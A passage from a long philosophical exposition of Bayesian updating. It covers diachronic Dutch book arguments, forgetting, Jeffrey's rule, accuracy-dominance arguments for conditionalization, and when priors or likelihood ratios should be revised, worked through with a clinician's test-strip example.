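If a sure loss does not show that the drinker is irrational, it is unclear why it should show that the clinician who plans to move to 0.75 is. Briggs proposes a test that depends on a distinction between incoherence and self-doubt. A person who believes both P and not-P must be wrong about something, whatever the world is like. Someone who believes "I believe both P and not-P" doubts their own coherence, but that belief might be true, and holding it does not by itself make their beliefs incoherent.

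The test for incoherence is whether the bets a person actually accepts would lose on every supposition the person could make, including suppositions on which they would have had different credences and accepted different bets. If the drinker stays sober, they have only the first bet. On the supposition that they had ten drinks and could not drive safely, that bet would have gained 2 units, so the drinker is self-doubting but not incoherent.

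The clinician seems to have the same escape, but Briggs rules it out by adopting Lewis's assumption that the clinician cannot mistake the evidence. If the strip does not turn black, the clinician holds only Monday's two tickets, which would have gained $61.50 on the supposition that the strip was black and the patient healthy. Under Lewis's assumption, the clinician has learned that the strip is not black, which excludes that supposition, and the clinician loses $13.50 on every remaining one.

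Mahtani objects that knowledge of one's own credences is evidence too. *Diachronic Dutch Books*, an earlier version of a 2012 paper, considers people who violate Reflection but will know their later credence once they have it. Suppose the drinker will know tonight whether they feel sure of driving safely, perhaps because someone offers a bet and they notice how they respond. The remaining suppositions are then all consistent with that knowledge, so the drinker loses under every one and fails the test. But noticing one's own state of mind cannot make harmless self-doubt incoherent.

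Briggs accepted this result in correspondence. On this stricter view, a coherent person must be certain that they will conditionalize, and doing so by luck is not enough. Mahtani answers with the case of a chess spectator who hears from a master that one of the players can force checkmate in two moves. The spectator quickly and correctly works out which player it is, but is not quite certain of the reasoning. It would be harsh to call that spectator incoherent.

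The published version, *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* (2012), concludes that philosophers ought to reject all two-time betting arguments, including Lewis's. Mahtani later proposed a less sweeping test, which varies the meanings of the sentences that people bet on. Under this test, people who violate Reflection do not count as incoherent, because some of the bets against them are about "credence", a word that can be reinterpreted. The test does not settle whether Lewis's argument succeeds. Rescorla agrees with Mahtani's objection to Briggs but rejects the later test, arguing that people bet on propositions, not on uninterpreted sentences.

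Rescorla's own solution works better. The book against the drinker works only if the bookmaker knows how the drinker feels. If the bookmaker mistakes a drunk customer for a sober one and doesn't offer the second bet, the drinker wins 2 units when driving would be unsafe. No other book would guarantee a loss either, because Rescorla proves that a person who conditionalizes is safe from a sure loss even if they violate Reflection.

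The theorem does not apply to the drinker, who will not conditionalize after ten drinks. A bookmaker who knows how drink affects the drinker can use Lewis's bets, with "I have had ten drinks" as the evidence. The loss comes from the drunken shift, not from the sober person's distrust of it. The same bets work against a clinician who plans to move to 0.75 and against one who only predicts that panic will cause the move. On Monday, the first clinician's credences conflict with the plan, while the second has coherent credences and accurately predicts a future mistake.

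### Forgetting

Conditionalization never lowers a credence of 1, because something certain remains certain on any supposition that the person thinks possible. Forgetting something one was certain of therefore violates the rule. In William Talbott's 1991 example, someone eating spaghetti for dinner is certain of it, but will later remember only that they have spaghetti for about one dinner in ten. Their credence in having had spaghetti that evening will then be 0.1, and it's hard to see what else it should be.

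Mahtani suggests amending the rule so that it accounts for lost evidence as well as gained evidence. A person's credences would have to match their earlier conditional credences only if the person had kept all their earlier evidence. The person who forgot the spaghetti would then not have violated the amended rule.

A person should sometimes lose confidence despite having forgotten nothing. In an example from Frank Arntzenius, monks toss a fair coin to decide whether a traveller will reach Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If the traveller goes by the sea, the monks will replace the memory of it with one of mountains. A traveller who goes by the mountains is certain of seeing them on the way. On arrival, the traveller still remembers the mountains correctly, but should have a credence of only 1/2 in having seen them, because the memory would be there either way.

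These cases suggest that a person's credences should fit the evidence they have now. Hedden and the philosopher Sarah Moss defended general versions of this idea in separate papers in 2015. They hold that rational requirements apply to a person at a moment, and that any requirement linking different moments must follow from those. One of Hedden's reasons concerns personal identity. If a machine destroyed a person and made two perfect copies, it would be strange if what the copies ought to believe depended on whether either of them is the original.

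On this view, moving from 3/7 on Monday to 0.75 on Tuesday is not wrong in itself. Critics have to argue that 0.75 does not fit Tuesday's evidence. Hedden can argue this because he thinks a body of evidence supports exactly one credence. A subjective Bayesian, who accepts any coherent prior, cannot argue this and would have to say only that the clinician now has a different opinion. The view does not excuse accepting, at the same time, three numbers that break the rule. A clinician who says on Tuesday that the strip is 3:1 evidence, that everything else supports odds of 1:4, and that the odds are now 3:1 is incoherent.

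### Uncertain evidence

Suppose the clinician glances at the strip in poor light and becomes only 70% confident that it is black. Jeffrey's rule for such cases takes the old conditional credences for each colour and averages them, weighted by the new credences in the colours:

$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = 0.7 \times \frac{3}{7} + 0.3 \times \frac{1}{29} = \frac{9}{29} \approx 0.31$$

The glance raised the odds of sickness from 1:4 to 9:20, so it acted as a likelihood ratio of 1.8, much weaker than the 3:1 of a strip that is certainly black. This likelihood ratio rises from 1:7 to 3:1 as the clinician's new credence in "black" rises from 0 to 1, and it is exactly 1 when the credence stays at its starting value of 0.42.

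The rule requires that the glance affect the clinician's opinion of sickness only through the strip's colour, leaving the conditional credences of 3/7 and 1/29 unchanged. This condition fails if the nurses dim the lights for patients who look ill, because the dim light is then also evidence of sickness.

When the condition holds, a betting argument that Armendt published in 1980 supports the rule. Suppose the clinician plans to respond to such a glance by raising the credence in sickness given black from 3/7 to 0.7, which puts the overall credence in sickness at 0.50. A bookmaker can buy the conditional ticket for $42.86 before the glance and sell it back for $70 afterwards, with side bets to spread the loss over the other outcomes. The argument has a restriction like the one on Lewis's. Gallow shows that people who follow Jeffrey's rule can themselves be open to a Dutch book if the possible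 glances would shift credence over overlapping propositions instead of one list of exclusive ones.

A defender of ordinary conditionalization might say that the clinician learned for certain that the strip looked a particular way. If 58% of black strips and 18% of other strips look like that in poor light, the likelihood ratio for black is 29:9. Conditionalizing on the look gives a credence of 0.7 in black and 9/29 in sickness, as Jeffrey's rule does. Jeffrey doubted that people generally have such a proposition to conditionalize on. They often cannot describe how a thing looked except by saying how confident it left them, and they may not be certain even of the description.

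Jeffrey's rule can give different results depending on the order of the evidence. Suppose a glance at the strip sets the clinician's credence in black to 0.7, and a talk with a colleague who has examined the patient sets the credence in sickness to 0.5. To avoid this, the clinician can instead record each piece of evidence as a likelihood ratio. The glance gives 29:9 for black, and the colleague gives 4:1 for sickness, which moves the odds of sickness from 1:4 to even.

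| | Credence in sick | Credence in black |
|---|---|---|
| Glance first, then colleague | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Colleague first, then glance | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Both as ratios, in either order | 0.64 | 0.83 |

The order matters in the first two rows because the amount of evidence needed to "set black to 0.7" depends on the current credence. From the starting credence of 0.42, it takes a ratio of 29:9. After talking to the colleague, the credence in black is already 0.6, and getting to 0.7 takes only 14:9. The computer scientist Judea Pearl recommended stating uncertain evidence as a ratio for this reason, and called it virtual evidence. Multiplying ratios gives the same result in any order, provided the glance and the colleague's opinion are independent given the colour and the patient's condition.

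### Changes of mind without a learned proposition

Jeffrey went further and held that a rational change of credence need not come from learning a proposition, or even from a shift in confidence about one. He called this view radical probabilism. Suppose a clinician's credence that a patient is sick rises from 0.2 to 0.4 over an hour-long visit. The clinician can't say which sign or thought caused the change, and had no plan for it. On Jeffrey's view, the clinician may still be rational.

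Even in these cases, the clinician's credences must be coherent at each moment, and if the clinician can predict how they will respond to particular evidence, the two-day books apply again. The clinician's expected later credence must also equal the present one. A clinician with no plan violates this limit if their present credence is 0.2 but they think there is a 42% chance of ending up at 0.75 and a 58% chance of ending up at 1/29, which average to 0.335.

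A bookmaker can sell the clinician a ticket for 33.5 cents that pays one cent for each percentage point of the clinician's credence in sickness on Tuesday. The bookmaker also buys a $1 ticket on sickness from the clinician for 20 cents. Whatever the clinician's credence is on Tuesday, the first ticket pays exactly enough to buy back the second, so the clinician loses 13.5 cents. This is the same loss per dollar as in Lewis's book, but here the bookmaker doesn't need to know what the clinician will learn or how the clinician will respond.

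The argument is a version of the one for Reflection, so it has the same exceptions. For example, a drinker may reasonably expect to become more confident about driving. Radical probabilists can exclude changes caused by drink or drugs by requiring present credences to match expected later ones only when the person regards the change as sound thinking. Their theory does not provide a general way to tell which changes are sound.

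A person whose hypotheses are all false may seem to have reason to depart from the rule, even when the likelihoods are known. Suppose someone considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads a third of the time or two thirds of the time, and gives each a credence of 1/2. Each head doubles the odds of the second hypothesis, and each tail halves them. If the coin is actually fair, the person's credences will keep returning to 1/2 and swinging away again, sometimes almost to 0 or 1, even though each step obeys Bayes' rule. Someone who noticed the pattern might sensibly stop updating. But the trouble lies in the list of hypotheses, because conditionalization would have led the person to the hypothesis of a fair coin if they had given it any positive credence at the start.

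### When the likelihood ratio can be wrong

Radical probabilism raises a problem for the idea of an incoherent triplet. Any change from one credence to another can be written as multiplying the odds by some ratio, as long as both credences are strictly between 0 and 1. The clinician who went from 1:4 to 3:1 multiplied the odds by 12. If "likelihood ratio" just means the factor by which someone's odds changed, no triplet can break the rule.

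Bayes' rule constrains a triplet only if something other than the prior and posterior fixes the likelihood ratio. In the clinic, the strip's record fixes it at 3:1, whatever the clinician thinks afterwards. A ratio the clinician wrote down before the test would also fix it. If the clinician instead calculates the ratio afterwards by dividing the posterior odds by the prior odds, the triplet will always fit the rule, so the rule doesn't constrain it.

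If the likelihood ratio is fixed at 3:1, the clinician's shift in odds is four times as large as Bayes' rule allows. Further evidence with a ratio of 4:1, such as a colleague's opinion or the hour spent with the patient, would account for the difference. If the clinician has such evidence, the posterior of 3:1 is correct, but it is based on both the strip and the other evidence. A clinician who says that the odds are 3:1 given the black strip alone cannot use this defence, because all three numbers then concern the same evidence and the four-bet book applies to them.

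## The argument from accuracy

Every argument so far has depended on what the clinician would pay or choose, so a critic can blame the clinician's valuations rather than their beliefs. The argument from accuracy doesn't use prices. It starts from the idea that a credence is better the closer it is to the truth, and it is meant to show that incoherent credences are further from the truth than they need to be, whatever the truth is.

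An accuracy penalty measures how far a credence is from the ideal, which is 1 for a truth and 0 for a falsehood. The most common penalty is squared error. A credence of 0.2 that a patient is sick receives a penalty of (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 if the patient is sick and 0.2² = 0.04 if the patient is healthy. Meteorologists have graded forecasts this way since Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950.

De Finetti used squared error as an alternative to betting. He imagined a person who states some numbers and pays a fine equal to their total squared error. The numbers are coherent exactly when no other numbers would bring a smaller fine in every outcome. A fine is still a practical cost, and in 1998 Joyce set out to replace it with a purely intellectual fault. In his 2009 paper *Accuracy and Coherence*, he treats the penalty as a tool that other people can use to assess someone's opinions, even if that person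 isn't trying to minimize it.

### Scoring the faulty triplet

The clinician's credences are 0.2 in sickness, 0.9 in a black strip if the patient is sick, 0.3 in a black strip if the patient is healthy, and 0.75 in sickness if the strip turns black. The last three are conditional. De Finetti counted a conditional credence only if its condition held, as a bookmaker does with a conditional bet. If the patient is sick and the strip turns black, the 0.3 doesn't count, and the squared errors add up to 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.25² = 0.713.

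Two other sets of credences do better than the clinician's in all four outcomes:

| Credences, in the order above | Sick, black | Sick, not black | Healthy, black | Healthy, not black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician: 0.2, 0.9, 0.3, 0.75 | 0.713 | 1.450 | 1.093 | 0.130 |
| Small shift: 0.2342, 0.919, 0.243, 0.674 | 0.699 | 1.431 | 1.082 | 0.114 |
| Coherent: 0.28, 0.9, 0.22, 0.614 | 0.677 | 1.328 | 1.064 | 0.127 |

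The small shift comes from the four-bet book, in which the clinician bought $100 and $75 tickets at prices of 0.75 and 0.3, and sold $25 and $45 tickets at prices of 0.9 and 0.2. The shift lowers the two credences at which the clinician bought by 0.076 and 0.057, and raises the two at which they sold by 0.019 and 0.0342. Each change is 0.00076 times the stake in dollars.

To see why this works, let x be a credence and let v be 1 or 0, depending on whether the proposition is true. Buying a ticket of size s at price x brings a gain of s(v − x), and selling one is the same with a negative s. If the credence falls by a small multiple t of the stake, its penalty becomes

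$$(v - x + ts)^2 = (v-x)^2 + 2t \times s(v-x) + t^2s^2$$

The total penalty in a given outcome, summed over the credences that count in that outcome, changes by 2t times the result of the bets plus t² times the sum of the squared stakes. With the stakes scaled so that the largest is 1, the result of the bets is −0.135 in every outcome. At t = 0.076, the first term is −0.0205 in every outcome and the second is never more than 0.0102, so the penalty always falls. For any Dutch book, a small enough t has the same effect, because t² shrinks faster than t. A sure loss means that the person's numbers, taken together, are wrong in the same direction whatever happens, so a small step the other way brings them closer to the truth.

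The shifted set is still incoherent, since its prior and likelihoods imply a posterior of 0.536, not 0.674. So a person can gain accuracy without becoming coherent. The set in the last row obeys Bayes' rule, since its prior odds of 7:18 multiplied by its likelihood ratio of 45:11 give its posterior odds of 35:22, a credence of 0.614.

Like the Dutch book argument, the argument from accuracy would be worthless if it applied equally to coherent people, but it does not. A coherent set of credences comes from a probability distribution, and under that distribution any other set has an expected penalty at least as high. The excess is the squared difference between the two sets' values for each credence, multiplied by the probability that the credence counts, and summed over all the credences. The other set therefore cannot have a lower penalty in every outcome.

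The argument is weakest in its treatment of conditional credences. If the strip does not turn black, nothing makes the 0.75 accurate or inaccurate, so someone could doubt that a conditional credence should be judged by its accuracy at all. Joyce's theorems cover only unconditional credences, though Joyce notes that a theorem Dennis Lindley published in 1982 extends to conditional ones. The doubt matters less for an update plan, because the clinician will actually hold a credence of 0.75 if the strip turns black.

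### Accuracy and update plans

Hilary Greaves and David Wallace applied the idea to update plans in 2006. They asked which plan a person should expect to be most accurate, judging by the credences the person has now. Suppose the clinician has coherent credences on Monday and is choosing between moving to 0.75 and moving to 3/7 if the strip turns black. Monday's credences in "sick and black" and "healthy and black" are 0.18 and 0.24. Counting only the credence in sickness after a black strip, the expected penalties are

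$$0.18 \times 0.25^2 + 0.24 \times 0.75^2 \approx 0.146$$

$$0.18 \times \left(\tfrac{4}{7}\right)^2 + 0.24 \times \left(\tfrac{3}{7}\right)^2 \approx 0.103$$

The difference, 0.043, is 0.42 × (0.75 − 3/7)², the probability of a black strip times the squared distance between the two planned credences. Any planned credence other than 3/7 also raises the expected penalty. Greaves and Wallace proved the general result for all propositions at once and for a wide class of penalties.

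Douven had demanded an epistemic fault in the bonus for good explanations, and the bonus rule's expected loss of accuracy is one. In the three-ball urn, the rule gives the person a probability of 3/4, where conditionalization gives 2/3. By the person's own prior, this difference adds (1/12)², or about 0.007, to the expected penalty for inaccuracy.

The result assumes that the person's prior is the right standard for judging the plan. Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, doubt that doing badly by that standard is enough to show inconsistency. Buying a lottery ticket has a low expected value, but it is not inconsistent, and the ticket may win. Some theories of rational choice also allow people to avoid risk in ways that conflict with maximizing expected value.

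Pettigrew and Briggs therefore score the prior credences and the plan together, and look for another prior and plan that together score better in every outcome. Their theorem covers every proposition the person has an opinion about, but three numbers are enough to illustrate it. On Monday the clinician has a credence of 0.18 in "sick and black" and 0.42 in "black", and plans to have a credence of 0.75 in sickness if the strip turns black. The planned credence is scored only if the strip turns black.

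| "Sick and black", "black", planned credence | Black, sick | Black, healthy | Not black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician: 0.18, 0.42, 0.75 | 1.071 | 0.931 | 0.209 |
| Alternative: 0.25, 0.375, 2/3 | 1.064 | 0.898 | 0.203 |

In the second row, 0.25/0.375 = 2/3, so the plan is to conditionalize. Recognizing that the alternative is better does not require trusting Monday's credences.

The argument shows that the combination is faulty, but not which part of it is wrong. It also doesn't show that a person who really changes their mind has made a mistake. Pettigrew and Briggs compare that person to someone who buys cinema tickets in the morning and sells them in the afternoon for slightly less. The ticket buyer ends up with less money than if they had done neither, but each decision may have been sensible when they made it.

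A critic can also ask why anyone should add Monday's penalty to Tuesday's. Pettigrew and Briggs answer that it is better to be more accurate over a lifetime than less, but admit that they do not know how to settle the matter with someone who cares only about accuracy at a single time. *All About Actual Accuracy Dominance* offers the better reply that a person has the credences and the plan at the same time, so the sum covers two kinds of attitude rather than two days.

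Nielsen (2021), in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, found that one part of the theorem was false as first published. The error concerns evidence in which the person has zero credence. Suppose the clinician has a credence of 0 that the strip will turn green, and plans to become certain that it is black if it does. The definition of conditionalization allows this, because it puts no limit on plans for evidence with zero credence. But a plan to become certain that the strip is green would be more accurate if the strip turned green, and equally accurate otherwise. Nielsen repairs the argument by also requiring that a plan give a credence of 1 to whatever the person learns. Pettigrew (2020) extends the argument to people who may become certain of something false.

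### Which penalties are allowed

All these results depend on how the penalty works. Absolute error, the plain distance between a credence and the truth, gives absurd results, though it seems just as natural as squared error and Patrick Maher and Paul Horwich have both defended it. Joyce's example is a fair die, with a credence of 1/6 in each face. Whichever face comes up, the total absolute error is 5/6 + 5 × 1/6, or about 1.67. Someone with a credence of 0 in every face has a total error of only 1, even though one of the faces must come up. Under squared error, the credences of 1/6 have a total error of about 0.83, while the credences of 0 still have a total error of 1.

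Other powers of the error, except the square, fail less severely. If the penalty is the cube of the distance, a clinician whose credence in sickness is 0.2 would expect to do best by moving to 1/3, without any new evidence. Most writers therefore require a penalty to be strictly proper, which means a person with coherent credences always expects their own credences to have a lower penalty than any others. Squared error meets this requirement, as does the logarithmic penalty, which is minus the logarithm of the credence the person gave to what happened.

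Joyce argues that a penalty should be strictly proper. If it is not, some coherent people will expect other credences to be at least as accurate as their own, which undermines their reliance on their own. But any coherent set of credences could be the right one to hold, since a person might know that the objective chances are exactly those numbers, and a penalty should not count against credences that are clearly right.

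This seems to assume what the argument is meant to prove, since the requirement protects only coherent credences. Joyce's best answer is a theorem with a weaker premise. It applies to credences in a finite list of propositions of which exactly one is true. The penalty must be finite, change smoothly as credences change, and fall when every credence moves towards the truth. Joyce then adds only that no other set of credences may do at least as well as a coherent set in every outcome. These conditions imply that for every incoherent set, some coherent set does better in every outcome.

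The added premise is that coherent credences are permissible, and the conclusion is that incoherent ones are not, so the argument isn't circular. No penalty that meets Joyce's other conditions makes both kinds of credences permissible, so a critic who wants to permit both cannot do it by choosing a more generous penalty. The critic has to reject one of those conditions, accept that some coherent credences are always inferior, as absolute error implies for the die, or deny that doing worse in every outcome is a fault. The last option seems the most promising.

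Adding the penalties for separate credences resembles the package principle, a weak point of the Dutch book argument, but the accuracy argument can do without this assumption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), the strongest version of the theorem about credences at one time requires only a continuous, strictly proper penalty. Ben Levinstein's objection is harder to avoid. He points out that how much a proposition matters can depend on how the world turns out. A person's well-being matters greatly to someone who falls in love with them, and much less to someone who never meets them. If accuracy about the patient counts double when the patient is sick, a clinician with a credence of 0.2 would expect a credence of 1/3 to do best. The penalty is then no longer strictly proper, and the argument for coherence fails.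 A defender can reply that importance and accuracy are different things, but then has to explain why a person should care about accuracy that ignores importance.

Accuracy may also not be the only thing that makes opinions good. In Graham Oddie's example, the flag of Suriname has one star. A person who is certain that it has two has a squared error of 2, while a person who is evenly split between two and three has a lower error of 1.5. Oddie thinks the first person is nearer the truth, because two is closer to one than three is. In *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress* (2024), Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson also cast doubt on accuracy as the sole epistemic value.

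### A better set that nobody can point to

Aaron Bronfman raised a problem for anyone who accepts a family of penalties. Under each penalty, some set of credences does better than the incoherent set in every outcome, but that set may differ from one penalty to another. For example, the small shift in the clinic beats the clinician's credences under squared error, but under the logarithmic penalty it does worse if the patient is sick and the strip is not black, where its penalty is 3.965 and the clinician's is 3.912. If no single set is better under every acceptable penalty, moving to any of these sets risks a loss of accuracy.

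Joyce replies that an incoherent person is still worse off than a coherent one, because they can know, just from the properties of the penalties, that a better set of probabilities exists. Joyce also argues that the problem disappears if a single penalty is correct in each context, even if nobody knows which. For contexts where only accuracy matters, Joyce favours squared error. One reason, from Reinhard Selten, is that squared error is symmetric. If one of two rival sets of probabilities is right, the error of the other should be the same size whichever one is right.

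Bronfman's problem is milder in the clinical example than it could be, because the coherent set 0.28, 0.9, 0.22 and 0.614 also scores better than the clinician's credences in every outcome under the logarithmic penalty.

But the clinician could not reasonably adopt that set, because the clinic's records support the 0.2, the 0.9 and the 0.3. If those three numbers stay fixed, only the posterior can change. Lowering it reduces the penalty if a patient with a black strip is healthy but increases the penalty if the patient is sick, so no set that keeps the three numbers is better in every outcome. Changing the posterior to 3/7, which fits the records, raises the total penalty from 0.713 to 0.977 if the patient is sick and the strip is black. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson raised this objection using the example of a trick coin, and suggested that a person whose credences match the evidence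 may have good reason to ignore more accurate credences that do not.

Pettigrew's argument for matching credences to known chances provides an answer. On this argument, a person's credences are faulty if some other set of credences has a lower expected penalty under every set of chances that might be the true one. If the clinician knows that the clinic's figures are the chances, only one set of chances is possible, and under it correcting the posterior to 3/7 lowers the expected penalty by 0.043. The clinician therefore has a reason to make the correction that the records support, but that reason is based on expected accuracy. It also depends on a principle that chances deserve this deference, which, according to the encyclopedia, still needs an explanation.

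Dominance also fails as a guide if a person's credences affect the facts. In an example from the encyclopedia, a mind-reader controls whether X is true and makes it true if a person has a credence of 0.8 in X and 0.1 in not-X. For any other pair of credences, the mind-reader arranges the facts to make the person inaccurate. The coherent alternatives that look more accurate whether X is true or false would turn out less accurate if the person adopted them. Greaves used cases like this to argue that pursuing accuracy can reward irrational belief. Konek and Levinstein try to answer this argument in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*. Joyce and Pettigrew accept that coherence is not required in such cases. The problem does not arise in the clinic example, because the patient is sick or healthy whatever the clinician thinks.

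### Infinitely many propositions

The accuracy argument only partly extends to credences in infinitely many propositions. Kelley (2020), in *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets*, proves for a wide range of penalties that any incoherent set of credences still has a coherent rival that does at least as well in every outcome and better in some. But unlike in the finite case, some coherent sets also have such rivals.

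Kelley and Neth's *Accuracy and Infinity* illustrates this with a lottery in which every whole number is equally likely to be drawn. Each number must then have a probability of zero, and so must "the number is at most N", for every N. A person who has a credence of 0 in every "at most N" proposition is coherent. But whatever number is drawn, infinitely many of these propositions are true, and each adds 1 to the person's squared error, so the total is infinite. Someone who is certain, for no reason, that the number will be 1 does better. If the number is 50, that person is wrong about only 49 of the propositions, for a total of 49.

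In the odd lottery, each single number has probability zero, so these probabilities cannot add up to 1. Kelley gives a second example in which the same problem arises without this feature. It assigns a credence of 1/√(N+1) to "the number is at least N", where the number might be a random physical quantity such as the energy from a particle collision. For every N above the true number, the squared error is 1/(N+1), and these errors have no finite sum.

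Kelley and Neth argue that subjective Bayesians must either restrict which propositions a person may have opinions about, which fits badly with allowing any coherent prior, or give up the principle that credences are irrational if others are more accurate in every outcome. Coherence is again enough to satisfy that principle if the propositions form a list of exclusive alternatives, but people also have opinions about combinations of alternatives. Sean Walsh proposes another remedy, giving each successive proposition half the weight of the one before. This keeps the total finite, but accuracy about propositions late in the list hardly counts.

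The argument against the faulty triplet still holds because the clinician's four credences concern only a few propositions. But if someone has opinions about every possible reading of a blood test, coherence may not be enough to rule out a rival set of credences that is more accurate in every outcome.

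## Which of the three numbers should change

The faulty clinician's credence of 0.75 had to change because the clinic's records support the prior and the likelihood ratio. Coherence alone does not determine which number in a triplet that breaks Bayes' rule should change. In the same way, the statements "every patient with a black strip is sick", "this patient's strip is black" and "this patient is healthy" cannot all be true, but logic alone does not determine which is false.

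A number can also be changed by any amount, whereas a statement is either kept or dropped. The clinician's posterior odds of 3:1 are four times the product of the prior odds of 1:4 and the likelihood ratio of 3:1. Any changes that remove this factor of four restore coherence. For example, the clinician could double the prior odds to 1:2 and halve the posterior odds to 3:2.

How far each number should move depends on how well supported it is. One method treats the three numbers as measurements with independent errors and adjusts them as little as possible, on a logarithmic scale, to fit Bayes' rule. If the posterior's error variance is four times as large as each of the other two, two thirds of the correction falls on the posterior. The prior odds then rise from 0.25 to 0.315, the likelihood ratio rises from 3 to 3.78, and the posterior odds fall from 3 to 1.19. But if the clinic had followed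 up 100 patients with black strips and found 75 of them sick, the posterior would be the best-supported number, and the prior or the ratio would have to change.

### A check that needs only directions

Some triplets are clearly incoherent even without exact numbers. A likelihood ratio below 1 must lower the odds, whatever the prior. Earl Warren treated the absence of sabotage as a sign of conspiracy. If he meant that it made a conspiracy more probable, his reasoning fails this check, because an absence of sabotage is less likely if there is a conspiracy than if there isn't.

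Warren did have a reason. In *Testimony of Hon. Earl Warren*, he agreed with the committee's chairman that saboteurs "would be fools to tip their hands now", and added that scattered attacks would have alerted the public and the authorities and spoiled a larger operation. This argument raises the probability of quiet if there is a plot, but not above the probability of quiet if there is no plot, because people who plan no sabotage commit none. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most 1, and at 1 the quiet is no evidence either way.

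Warren's reasoning does support a narrower conclusion. Suppose someone starts with these credences:

| | Credence before | Probability of quiet so far | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plot | 80% | 0.99 | 88.3% |
| A plot timed for one day | 10% | 0.95 | 10.6% |
| A plot of scattered attacks | 10% | 0.10 | 1.1% |

Given the quiet, any plot is probably a timed one, which fits Warren's remark that the sabotage to come was "timed just like Pearl Harbor was timed". But the quiet lowers the credence that there is a plot at all from 20% to under 12%, and it raises the credence in a timed plot by only 0.6 percentage points. That small rise is a poor basis for calling the quiet the most ominous sign in the whole situation.

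Changing the prior would not fix the mistake, because the check compares the posterior with whatever the prior was. Warren could have been very suspicious for other reasons, such as the maps he described of Japanese-owned land near airfields and factories. The absence of sabotage should still have left him less suspicious than the maps alone had made him.

### A coin that lands heads 312 times

Even a triplet that satisfies Bayes' rule can contain a number that should change. Suppose a claim has prior odds of 1 to 10<sup>100</sup>, and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 10<sup>94</sup> to 1. The posterior odds are 1 to a million. Yudkowsky advises people who reach such a result to ask whether the prior was too low or the evidence weaker than it seemed, rather than accept it.

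In his example, someone gives odds of 1 to 10<sup>100</sup> that a coin always lands heads rather than being fair, then tosses it 312 times and sees only heads. A fair coin does this with probability 1 in 2<sup>312</sup>, so the likelihood ratio is about 10<sup>94</sup>. The person is still almost certain that the coin is fair and that the heads were luck.

Luck of that kind is extremely improbable. The probability that a series of observations will ever favour a particular false hypothesis over the truth by K to 1 is at most 1/K. In simulations of a fair coin tossed up to 300 times, the evidence at some point favoured a 75% chance of heads over a 50% chance by 10 to 1 in about 8% of runs, and by 100 to 1 in about 0.8%. If everyone alive had tossed 312 coins every second since the universe began, the probability that anyone would have seen all 312 land heads at once is below 1 in 10<sup>65</sup>.

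Strong evidence for true hypotheses, by contrast, is common. *Strong evidence is common*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a person saying "I can juggle", which is massive evidence that they can. Anyone who reads a ten-digit random number becomes nearly certain of something that had prior odds of one in ten billion. A huge likelihood ratio in favour of a hypothesis that remains improbable is therefore a warning sign, but a low prior or a huge ratio alone is not.

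Any exact sequence of 312 tosses is as improbable as all heads if the coin is fair. But the hypothesis that someone rigged the coin to produce one particular irregular sequence is no more plausible than about 10<sup>94</sup> others like it, so its prior should be at most about 10<sup>-94</sup>. "Always heads" deserves a much larger prior, because anyone could name it in advance and two-headed coins exist. With prior odds of one in a million, the 312 heads would give posterior odds of about 10<sup>88</sup> to 1 that the coin always lands heads.

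The likelihood ratio may be wrong instead. The figure of 10<sup>94</sup> assumes that only chance could produce such a record from a fair coin. If there is one chance in a billion that somebody faked a record of all heads, the evidence has a probability of at least 10<sup>-9</sup> when the coin is fair, so the ratio cannot exceed a billion. Keeping the old prior then gives odds of 1 to 10<sup>91</sup>, and the person should conclude that the record is a fake. Correcting both the prior and the ratio gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 that the coin always lands heads. All of these triplets are coherent, so choosing among them requires knowledge of coins and fraud.

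### Changing a prior after the evidence

Revising a prior after seeing the evidence seems to violate conditionalization, which updates the credences a person actually had beforehand. The statistician I. J. Good raised this problem in a 1959 discussion printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*. He imagined an experimenter who settles on a very low prior for extra-sensory perception and then sees an astonishing result. "After it really happened," he said, "you might begin to doubt your original judgements." He thought people should, in theory, choose a prior in advance that keeps them consistent whatever happens, though this might be very difficult.

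The best defence of the change is that 10<sup>-100</sup> was a miscalculation. Suppose that, before any toss, the person would have admitted a one-in-a-billion chance that the reasoning behind that figure was wrong, and that the right figure might then be one in a billion. Their overall credence should have been at least 10<sup>-18</sup>, and 312 heads would have been more than enough to outweigh it. Replacing 10<sup>-100</sup> with 10<sup>-18</sup> corrects the original error. This is compatible with conditionalization, because the person has learned something besides the evidence.

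The same defence can be abused. Suppose the clinician sees a black strip, decides that half the patients must be sick after all, and multiplies even odds by 3:1. This gives the old posterior of 3:1, but the clinician has changed the prior to fit it and so has counted the strip twice, once in the prior and once in the likelihood ratio.

A sound reason for revising a prior would have been just as good before the evidence arrived. If the clinician discovers that the 20% figure came from another town, that is a reason to revise it whatever colour the strip turned. The test result may prompt the clinician to check the prior, but it cannot justify changing it. Even if each revision is justified, a person who checks priors only after unwelcome results will tend to drift towards the conclusions they like.

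Sometimes the evidence suggests a hypothesis that nobody had considered. In the 1959 discussion, the statistician George Barnard objected that people can never list every hypothesis, so their probabilities cannot properly add up to 1. The American statistician L. J. Savage answered that they can complete the list with "something else". Maurice Bartlett saw an inconsistency, since the new hypothesis would have a prior of zero one day and a positive one the next. Dennis Lindley replied that its prior had never been zero, because a small probability had been held in reserve and the stated probabilities were conditional on the truth being on the list. Barnard countered that the catch-all has no likelihood, because nobody knows how probable heads is given "something else". So someone who first thinks of two-headed coins after 312 heads can give that hypothesis some of the reserved probability,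 but Bayes' rule does not determine how much.

### Priors that no experience could overcome

A credence of 0 stays at 0 after updating on any evidence the person thought possible, so Good (1950), in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, suggested that no claim about the world should have a probability of exactly 0 or 1 unless the evidence logically settles it.

A positive prior can have the same effect. Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who claims magical powers and offers to save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by 10<sup>100</sup> zeros) for five dollars. The listener reasons that hardly anyone can ever affect so many people, and sets the prior at one over a googolplex. The stranger then opens a blazing hole in the sky.

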